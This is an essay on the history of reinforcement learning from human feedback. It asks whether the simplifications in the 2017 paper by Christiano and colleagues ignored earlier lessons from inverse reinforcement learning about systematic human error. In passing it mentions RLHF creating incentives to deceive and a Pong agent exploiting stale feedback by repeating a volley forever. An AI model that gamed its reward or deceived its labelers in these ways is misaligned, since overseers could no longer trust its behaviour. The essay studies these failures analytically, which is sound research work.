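# Deliberate Bets or Forgotten Lessons: The Simplifications of Early Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

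## What would show that a simplification was a deliberate bet?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare samples of that behaviour, a neural network learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system to score highly with that network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere then applied it to language models. By 2023 it had become the central method for finetuning leading language models, including GPT-4 and Claude, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's flaws by Casper, Davies and colleagues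 (2023).

Since 2000, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had worked on inferring what people want from what they do. They had published reasons why this is hard. For example, people make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour is a poor guide to their wishes unless one knows what the mistakes are. RLHF, as its designers built it in 2017 and others used it up to 2022, leaves out much of this. The simplification was a deliberate bet if the designers knew the objections and had a reason to go ahead anyway, and a forgotten lesson if they were unaware of them. The difference matters in practice because people who made a deliberate bet can say what would show that it had failed, and can reconsider if that happens. People who have never heard of an objection won't go back to check it.

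People who know the history well disagree about it. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that "vestigial assumptions" from earlier technologies return as blind spots in RLHF. They attribute the near absence of IRL from the RLHF literature to the engineering path that led to a stable version of the method. Lambert repeats this remark almost word for word in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his online textbook, so he still holds the view, but the repetition isn't a second piece of evidence for it.

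Lawrence Chan (2026) remembers it differently in *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*. As a student he worked on assistance games, a formal setting in which a machine helps a person whose wishes it has to learn. He grants that RLHF won in a "much cruder form" than that research proposed, but he thinks people gave up the richer formalisms for good reason, because they were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. But Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues still present assistance games in *AssistanceZero* as an alternative that would remove drawbacks of RLHF such as incentives to deceive, though they concede that researchers have so far explored them only in simple settings.

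Chan's testimony deserves some weight because it goes against his own early work. But he and Lambert are both explaining why a method spread, not what its designers had in mind when they simplified it. To determine that, we need to know exactly what they simplified.

### Rewards, and where they come from

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. A learning algorithm changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. In an Atari game, the score can be used as the reward, but for most things people want done, no such number exists. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Someone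 would have to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to produce a high number when the egg is cooking well. A simple stand-in formula is easy to write, but an agent can often increase that number without doing what anyone wanted.

IRL algorithms instead infer a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car. The algorithm uses recordings of human drivers to work out how much weight the drivers give each feature of the situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a car on the resulting reward function.

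*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts from the assumption that the observed behaviour is optimal, but people do not behave optimally. As Chan puts it, anything a person does can be explained by supposing that they wanted it, that they would have done it whatever they wanted, or some mixture of the two. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from behaviour alone, so they have to add a human error model, an assumption about how people's choices depart from what they really want. The usual model in IRL assumes that people choose noisily, picking each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them. Better actions are then more likely, but no action is impossible.

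### How RLHF works

RLHF replaces demonstrations with judgments, which are often easier to give. Plenty of people who could not do a backflip can tell a good one from a bad one. Casper and colleagues divide the procedure into three steps:

1. Collect feedback. The system produces samples of behaviour, such as two short video clips of a robot or two answers to a user's question, and a labeler (a person paid to judge them) marks the better one.
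2. Fit a reward model. A neural network learns to give each sample a number, so that the numbers predict the labelers' choices.
3. Train against it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system to earn high numbers from the reward model. With language models, engineers usually add a cost for moving too far from the model they started with, known as a KL penalty.

In practice teams go round this loop several times, or run the steps side by side.

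The second step needs a rule that links numbers to choices, and here the human error model comes in. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who had published it in 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to the successive moments of clip A, and $R(B)$ for the same sum over clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

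$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose the rewards in clip A add up to 3 and those in clip B to 1. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^1$ about 2.7, the formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 88%. Only the gap between the sums matters, so 103 against 101 also gives 88%. A gap of zero gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

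To fit the model, the algorithm penalizes each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the labeler picks A and 2.13 if the labeler picks B. In the second case, the algorithm adjusts the rewards so that the model gives B a higher probability.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 12% of cases in which someone is expected to pick B are slips, and their frequency depends only on the gap in reward. The formula has no term for a labeler who could not see what was happening in the clip, or for two labelers who want different things. If a clip misleads everyone in the same way every time, the comparisons are perfectly consistent and the mistake becomes part of the fitted reward. Apart from differences in setting, the formula is also the same exponential rule that IRL researchers were using for actions. Any objections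 they had published to that rule before 2017 are therefore relevant to RLHF as well, and it is fair to ask what happened to them.

### Bets, silences and lapses

A simplification was a deliberate bet if the researchers who made it knew the objection to it and gave a reason for going ahead that addresses that objection. Christiano and colleagues explain that they did not rely on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it needs demonstrations, and people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike theirs. Their choice of comparisons over demonstrations was therefore a bet. But their reason does not address the mistakes people make when they compare, so their discussion of IRL does not show that they made a deliberate bet about those mistakes.

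Researchers sometimes state an assumption without explaining why they made it. The formula above adds up the rewards in a clip without giving later ones less weight. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues remark that one could interpret this as assuming the person is indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that discounting would also have been a reasonable choice. They don't say why they chose not to discount. The choice hardly matters for clips of one or two seconds, but the pattern is common. "Stated simplification" is a fair name for it, since a later researcher can at least find the assumption and question it.

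A paper's silence about an objection is harder to interpret. Christiano and colleagues thank Owain Evans for reading a draft of their 2017 paper. Evans had published work on inferring the preferences of people with biases, and had written a 2016 workshop paper with Jan Leike, the second author of the 2017 paper. The bibliography lists the workshop paper but nothing on biases. Someone on the team had probably heard of the problem, but the acknowledgment does not show that anyone discussed it, let alone what they decided. Such a case is neither a bet nor a lapse, because people close to the work knew the objection but the paper contains no reply to it.

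In the remaining case, the forgotten lesson, a published objection applies to a later method, but the method's authors neither answer it nor show any sign of knowing about it. The lack of any sign doesn't prove that they were unaware of it. A single dated email or a slide from an old talk could show that they knew, so a verdict of "forgotten lesson" is provisional in a way that a verdict of "bet" is not.

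Lambert and colleagues draw a related distinction between assumptions, which are explicit premises, and presumptions, which are implicit ones that practitioners follow as common practice. The distinction is useful, but it sorts premises only by whether anyone stated them. To tell whether researchers forgot a lesson or merely left it unstated, one also has to find out what they knew.

The reason for a deliberate bet can also stop applying. Christiano later called RLHF a "basic solution", meant to make work on harder alignment problems easier. A forum post on the survey by Casper and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, quotes him and objects that the method instead underwent "capabilities capture", with its effect on what AI systems can do overshadowing its effect on safety. If researchers chose a simplification in 2017 because it would do for now, a team that kept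 it in 2022 needed its own reason. Evidence that a simplification was deliberate would also not show that it was a good choice, and a lapse may be harmless.

### How far to trust the record

The best evidence is the text of the paper, because its authors wrote it before they knew how the method would turn out and all of them put their names to it. The next best is other papers and essays by the same people from the same years. These are good evidence of what the team knew. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had also co-written a 2016 paper that Casper and colleagues cite for the problem of supervising a system with limited human time, so the 2017 team knew about that problem. Such writings are weaker evidence of why the team chose a method, since a person may know an objection and choose the method for other reasons.

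Recollection ranks last as evidence. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and says he still stands behind those reasons. He published this in January 2023, about two months after the launch of ChatGPT, in response to people who thought the research had done harm. His account may still be true, but someone defending well-known work naturally tends to remember the reasons that have held up, so it would be stronger evidence if the same reasons appeared in something he wrote at the time.

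In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, people already remembered Christiano's early views differently. Oliver Habryka, a critic, recalled Christiano once thinking it quite unlikely that RLHF would have as large an effect as it had in ChatGPT, but added that he might be misremembering and that some of the old exchanges were online and worth looking up. Christiano presented his position as unchanged. Admissions are more believable when they reflect badly on the speaker, and Christiano made one in the same discussion when he called it a "big miscalculation" to have expected the more ambitious follow-up methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. But that admission concerns the timing of later work, so it isn't evidence of why he and his co-authors modelled human error as they did.

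Omissions from a 2017 paper need particular care because space was short. The paper appeared at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference of the time. NIPS's *Call for Papers* (2017) limited submissions to eight pages, including figures and tables, and under the conference's formatting rules the organisers would reject anything longer without review. Authors with so little space give it to the algorithm and the results, and they may leave out only what reviewers were least likely to ask for. But references did not count towards the eight pages, so pointing to an objection would have taken half a line. The page limit also cannot explain omissions from a long technical report.

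The field's published work has a similar gap. Casper and colleagues write that research and product teams know many of the shortcomings of RLHF, but that little public work had described them systematically. Lambert and colleagues remark that RLHF papers hardly mention IRL. That is more accurate for the literature in general than for the founding paper by Christiano and colleagues, which cites IRL and even describes its work as a special case of the assistance game. Each paper therefore has to be checked separately for evidence that its simplifications were deliberate.

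Publication dates settle some cases, because nobody can forget an objection that hasn't been published yet. The 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues mixes old problems with new findings, so it cannot serve as a list of what people overlooked in 2017. The problem of supervising with limited human time was in print by 2016, so a team working in 2017 could have forgotten it. The survey also cites a finding that people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time, but this comes from Saunders and colleagues in 2022, too late for the 2017 team to have forgotten it.

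The 2017 paper also contained a warning that was available to anyone who later adapted its method to language models. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. They concluded that feedback generally has to continue while the system learns.

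## What had research on inferring rewards from behaviour learned by 2017?

Christiano and colleagues posted their paper in June 2017, seventeen years after the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Several of the sharpest criticisms of IRL had appeared in the previous eighteen months. Some apply only when a machine watches a person carry out a task, not when the person compares two clips. Others concern the gap between what people want and what they choose, which exists whether they are driving a car or saying which clip is better.

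### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose a woman walks to the same café every morning by the shortest route. A reward of 1 for arriving would explain this, but so would a reward of 10, or a penalty for every minute she spends anywhere else. The Gradient's article points out the most trivial solution, a reward of zero everywhere, which solves every inverse reinforcement learning problem because it makes all behaviour optimal.

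Ng and Russell's remedy was a heuristic. Among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, their algorithms look for one that scores it as far above the alternatives as possible. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which scores all behaviours equally. But the reward with the widest margin is not guaranteed to match what the person actually wants.

Roboticists could tolerate this ambiguity. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function but still performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by that unknown reward. Their result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb. It doesn't matter which of the fitting rewards the algorithm finds if the car only has to drive as well as the expert, but it does matter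 when the machine has to act in situations the expert never faced or do better than the expert.

Comparisons remove some of the ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere predicts an even split on every pair of clips, so labelers who consistently prefer one clip would contradict it. The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless, since adding the same number to every clip's total doesn't change which clip is best. A designer of RLHF could therefore set aside the oldest lesson in IRL fairly safely, at least while assuming that people's choices reflect what they want.

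### Random mistakes and systematic ones

That assumption is the weak point. If an algorithm takes the person to be perfectly rational, a single careless action is enough to rule out the true reward. Later researchers therefore allowed for error. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) computed a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one, and Ziebart and colleagues (2008) introduced maximum-entropy IRL. Both took the person to be "noisily expert", as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it. In symbols, this is the exponential rule described earlier, applied to single actions or to whole courses of action, with a number $\alpha$ that sets how reliable the person is:

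$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha V(a)}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person. A higher $\alpha$ makes mistakes rarer, and with $\alpha = 0$ the person chooses at random. A descendant of maximum-entropy IRL was still the most popular version of the method in 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer.

The noise model is convenient because random slips tend to cancel out as data accumulate. But a mistake that someone makes every day doesn't cancel out, and more data only increases the algorithm's confidence in the wrong answer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman raised this objection in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, published in December 2015, a year and a half before the RLHF paper. They give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify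 what the person values.

Their alternative was to write the bias into the model and infer it together with the preferences. One bias they used is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. A person with this bias takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's \$110 feels like \$55. If the same choice is a month away, \$100 after 30 days or \$110 after 31, they plan to wait for the \$110, since the two amounts feel like \$3.23 and \$3.44. But when the thirtieth day comes, they abandon that plan and take the \$100.

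To see what difference this makes, Evans and his co-authors simulated a character, Alice, looking for somewhere to eat on a small grid. She takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop just before she gets there. If she wanted a doughnut, an identical shop was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. So either her choices are very noisy, or she set out for the café and failed to foresee the temptation.

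In another test the character chose doughnuts in two episodes out of three. The model that allowed for temptation still gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the remaining episode as noise. Evans and colleagues also showed walks like Alice's to 120 people, who gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation. Those people had first seen two episodes that suggested a taste for the café, so the experiment favoured that answer.

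A probability of 0.59 isn't much better than a coin toss, and the model found the right bias because the researchers had put it on the list of possibilities. They also tried every combination of settings on a coarse grid, which is feasible only for a problem as small as their toy town. By the end of 2015, researchers knew that systematic error was a different problem from noise and could handle a few known biases in very small worlds, but they had no method that someone training a neural network could simply have adopted.

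### What a wrong error model does

In early 2017, a few months before the RLHF paper, Steinhardt and Evans published an essay on misspecification in IRL, which occurs when the truth lies outside the set of explanations that the algorithm considers. If a misspecified weather model forecasts a dry day and it rains, everyone can see the error. But IRL is meant to infer people's values, which nobody can observe directly. The only check on the algorithm is how well it predicts people's actions, and a false account of someone's values can still predict their actions well.

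Some of their examples involve false beliefs. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes people know all the relevant facts will infer that the person wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the algorithm may infer that they like resetting passwords.

They also worked through an example of procrastination. A person has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one unit of effort on any day, and finishing brings a reward of unknown size that shrinks very slightly with each day's delay. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. The person in the example, like many people who care about their work, waits until the last day.

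Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on this sequence. After six days of waiting, the standard model, which allows only for noise, wrongly assigned a very high probability to the person not caring enough about the paper to write it. When the person did write it, the model attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and after nine days of observation its estimate of the reward was roughly what it had been before the first day. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

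Their most general argument is that the model that best predicts a person's behaviour can be wrong about what the person wants. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work in order to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but even small errors elsewhere would put its score below the first model's.

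One might reply that real behaviour is richer than this. A student working towards an exam studies differently from one who enjoys dull reading, and a model that captures the goal should predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans thought this reasonable, but an explanation can be closer to the truth and still predict less accurately. They pointed to language modelling, where linguists' theory of sentences as trees had led people to expect tree-based models to predict the next word best. Simpler models that treated text as a plain sequence did better.

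The essay's evidence is a set of thought experiments and one small simulation, which show that the failure is possible but not how common it is. Much of the essay also deals with problems that comparisons avoid, such as working out a pilot's actions from a video. But the argument about accuracy applies directly to RLHF, because RLHF also selects a reward model by how well it predicts people's choices.

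Later work has supported the worry. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues are still trying to make IRL work without assuming that people act almost optimally. But both the essay and a critique of IRL that Christiano published in 2015 were early enough to matter in June 2017.

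### A result that came too late

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm cannot learn both the rewards and the error model from behaviour alone. They first posted the paper in December 2017, six months after the RLHF paper, so Christiano and his co-authors could not have forgotten it, but people who later adapted RLHF to language models could have read it.

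Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns wishes into actions, including every bias and blind spot. An observer sees only the actions that come out, and even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can explain it in very different ways. For the woman who walks to her café every morning, three explanations always work:

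- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this walk whatever the reward is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates doing exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any planner and reward that fit the woman must together generate her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The three odd explanations come very close to this limit, because each adds only a line or two to that program. A sensible account, in which she likes coffee, misjudges the queue and gives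 in to pastries, has to specify her tastes and her failings. It will usually be longer, so a preference for simplicity favours the odd explanations.

More worryingly, both halves of the sensible account can be reversed, so that her wants are the opposite and her planner chooses actions that work against them. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer. A machine that adopted this account and tried to help her would do the reverse of what she wanted. More generally, if any reward is possible, then for every policy the machine might adopt there is some reward under which that policy does at least half as badly as the worst case.

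The part about simplicity is less rigorous than the rest. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They can only say that the argument holds for "reasonable" languages, which have no settled definition. But the basic point doesn't depend on the simplicity argument. The older ambiguities in IRL either make no difference or, in principle, go away if one watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity they describe remains, because the person might be irrational in all of them.

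They conclude that inferring rewards requires assumptions about people that observation cannot supply. RLHF makes one such assumption through the Bradley–Terry model, in which people pick the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out a labeler who always chooses what they hate, but not one who is reliably wrong about one particular kind of clip. The proof came too late for the 2017 team, but Steinhardt and Evans had published an informal version of the point early that year, writing that an IRL algorithm cannot learn how rewards lead to actions because it never observes the mental processes in between.

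### People teach, and they react to the learner

In June 2016, a year before the RLHF paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that treating the person as someone to be watched, as the criticisms so far do, is itself a mistake. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot looks on is teaching the robot badly. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps, show where the spare beans are and let the robot try. Standard IRL does not allow for any of this, because it assumes that the person is simply doing the task well.

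Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) was the original form of the assistance game, which has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward as their payoff, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it down by watching what the human does. Since both players gain when the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to pay attention.

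In a small example of how teaching differs from expert behaviour, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The human first makes two items in any combination. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert who considers only the immediate reward makes two staples. The robot infers that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average of that range and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first step and gains 4.1 on the second. With this robot, making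 one of each gives the higher total whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, although an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors then tried a larger version, in which a robot learned from a human's route across a grid. The expert's route went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond its location. The instructive route visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after instructive routes than after expert ones. The human was simulated by a program that planned its routes to suit the robot's learning algorithm.

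Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that working out the best pair of strategies remains very hard, and that their method assumes someone can program both players to follow an agreed plan, which they call infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster algorithm, but only after the RLHF paper. Not using CIRL in 2017 was therefore reasonable on practical grounds. The observation behind it, that labelers know they are training something, is easier to take into account. A labeler might pick the clip that nudges the system in the right direction over the clip that is actually better, and the Bradley–Terry model would treat that choice as a plain statement of preference.

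Experimenters had evidence by January 2017 that trainers do behave like this when they give scores. For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, which stood for a mild electric shock, and 50, which stood for praise and treats. Some trainers had a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green, some an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. After two rounds, every trainer had the "alright" dog.

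The trainers were now judging identical behaviour, but their scores varied with the dog they had started with. Trainers who had started with a bad dog gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those with an alright dog and −10.8 from those with a good dog. The gap between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but both differed clearly from the first. People rewarded the detour as progress in a bad dog and punished it in dogs they expected to do better.

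This was a problem for TAMER, a well-known system Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. TAMER treats a trainer's feedback as a measurement of a fixed quantity, how good an action is in a situation, and picks the action with the highest predicted value. MacGlashan and his co-authors showed it failing on a small wheeled robot. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw a ball by giving it many quick rewards, which added up to a large number. They also trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving forward.

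Their own algorithm, COACH, reads feedback as an estimate of what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The first term on the right is how well things will go if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on as usual, and the second is how well they will go if it acts as usual from the start. Suppose the walk across the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a bad dog, −4 for a good one, and zero for an alright one, which already takes the detour. But the trainers of alright dogs gave the lowest average feedback of the three groups, rather than zero. So the experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, and weaker evidence for this formula.

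Asking people which of two clips is better, instead of how good each one is, avoids much of this difficulty. A trainer whose standards rise as the dog improves will mark down both the detour and the best route, but will still prefer the best route. A broader caution still applies to comparisons. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that the nature of people's feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions the trainer receives. Anyone who collects human judgments therefore has to find out how the people giving them understand their task.

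### Learning from comparisons before 2017

By 2017, the idea of training a machine on comparisons was several years old. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with swarms of robots in mind. An expert can say whether a swarm is behaving well, but can hardly write a reward function for each robot or demonstrate what each should do. Christiano and his co-authors later gave much the same reason for preferring comparisons to demonstrations.

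In each round of APRIL, the machine tries out a policy, the expert says whether the result is better or worse than the previous best, and the algorithm updates its estimate of the expert's preferences. It then chooses the next policy to show by considering all the preferences that would fit the expert's answers so far. The algorithm describes each run by grouping the machine's sensor and motor readings into clusters and recording the share of time spent in each, so nobody has to design features by hand. It estimates the run's value as a weighted sum of those shares.

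The two tests were modest. In one, a car had to reach the top of a mountain, and in the other, a program had to set drug doses over twelve simulated months to shrink a tumour without poisoning the patient. The neural networks that chose the actions had two inputs and either 37 or 397 adjustable numbers. After about fifteen comparisons, APRIL matched an IRL algorithm that had received a complete expert demonstration, even though each comparison supplies only a single bit of information.

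However, a formula made the comparisons instead of a human expert, for example by always favouring the treatment that left the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Akrour and colleagues left robustness to noisy rankings for future research, so their results don't show how human mistakes would affect learning. They also remarked that an expert may like or dislike a run because of some fragment of it, and suggested learning from preferences about fragments.

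*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published the same year by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, already used short runs. An expert saw two policies start from the same situation and said which run was better. The algorithm chose its questions to discover the policy the expert had in mind with as few questions as possible. Wilson and colleagues reported that this worked on four benchmark problems.

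A weighted sum of the shares of time spent in each state, as in APRIL, does not depend on the order in which a run visits the states. A robot that picks up a cup and then pours gets the same value as one that pours first, if both spend the same time in each state. Networks with two inputs also could not play Atari games from the screen, which supplies thousands of pixels at every step. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2017 paper as extending these earlier methods to deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks choose the actions.

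## What did the 2017 paper simplify, and what did it say about it?

Christiano and colleagues likewise wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as APRIL and that their key contribution was its scale. Two of the three anonymous NIPS reviewers complained that this was not much of an advance. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones, and the other was unenthusiastic about a paper that mainly added neural networks and harder tasks.

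The paper has two versions. The longer one, which the team posted online in June 2017 and last revised in February 2023, includes remarks about labelers, costs and related research that the conference proceedings version omits, probably because of the eight-page limit. These remarks are still evidence of what the team had in mind, though the team thought readers could do without them.

### How the algorithm ran

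The three steps of RLHF run at the same time in this algorithm. Software sends a labeler pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour, and the labeler can answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards pairs marked "can't tell". The reward model keeps changing as new comparisons arrive, so the team chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with changing rewards.

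A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips this way from about 900 comparisons. According to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about the paper, this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and thought the result much less elegant.

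The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three neural networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the reward is the average of their rescaled outputs. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for situations that the comparisons cover well and to differ for others, so the team used these differences to choose which clips to show the labeler. The software draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, calculates each network's prediction for every pair, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. The labeler will probably see a pair if the three networks predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that clip A will be preferred, but probably not if all three predict 80%.

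Christiano and colleagues called this rule "a crude approximation" and reported that in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They wrote that the software should ideally choose the question whose answer would be most useful to the learner, but they left that to future work. Within a year and a half, some of the 2017 team, including Leike, Legg and Amodei, had tested the rule again and abandoned it. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dropped the ensemble because choosing clips by disagreement had been no better than choosing them at random and had slowed down updates to the reward model.

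### What kind of reward the model could learn

The remarks on the simplifications of the reward itself are short, and several are in footnotes, including the one on discounting. The comparison formula leaves discounting out, but the team's reinforcement learning algorithms use it. In the Atari games, each step counts 1% less than the one before. If the formula discounted at that rate, the last of a clip's 25 steps would count 79% as much as the first.

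In another footnote, Christiano and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the current observation and action, or in Atari games on the last four frames, which cover about a quarter of a second. Many ordinary wishes don't fit this assumption. Someone might want a robot to close every door it has opened, but a picture of an open door doesn't show who opened it. Christiano and colleagues also say where the assumption fails, and suggest letting the reward depend on the whole sequence of observations and using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next.

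Because only the difference between two totals matters, comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the rewards, which the team called "underdetermined." The team shifted the rewards to average zero.

Whether such a shift is safe depends on the task. Where the agent can end an episode early, adding 5 points per step makes it worthwhile to stay alive, and subtracting 5 can make it worthwhile to die at once. The team had removed early endings from their tasks because ending an episode when a robot falls over gives it a hint that falling is bad, and they wanted all such hints to come from the labelers. This also happened to make the shift harmless, since every policy then gains or loses the same amount. Anyone who used the method on tasks of variable length would have to reconsider whether a shift is safe.

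The most basic assumption is that some reward function generates the labelers' preferences. The paper states this as a condition. If such a function exists, the agent should score well on it, and researchers who know the function can measure how well. When researchers have no such function, they describe the goal in words and have a person judge the result. The algorithm fits a single reward function in both cases.

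### Allowing for random mistakes

When one clip is far better than the other, the plain Bradley–Terry formula gives a labeler almost no chance of choosing the worse one. If the clips' total rewards differ by 10, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. The labelers will have hit the wrong key more often than that, since they answered a question every three to five seconds, often with the arrow keys, for up to five hours in total.

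Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, whatever the clips contain. They explain that people have a constant probability of making an error, which doesn't fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. Half of the random answers favour each clip, so if $P$ is the probability from the plain formula, the corrected one is

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

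In the earlier example, with totals of 3 and 1, the probability that the labeler picks the better clip falls from 88% to 84%. That probability can't exceed 95%, however large the gap between the totals.

This makes the reward model less sensitive to slips. Suppose a labeler hits the wrong key on a pair with a gap of 10. Under the plain formula, the penalty is about 10 and falls by nearly one point for every point the algorithm narrows the gap, so one slip can distort the rewards considerably. With the correction, the penalty is about 3.0, and narrowing the gap from 10 to 8 reduces it by less than 0.01, so the slip has little effect on the rewards.

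The authors don't say where the 10% figure comes from. They list the correction among the changes that helped in early experiments and refer to a later section for an analysis of those changes, but none of the six tests in that section removes it. Those tests also used synthetic feedback, meaning that a program always chose the better clip by the task's true reward, so removing the correction would have revealed little.

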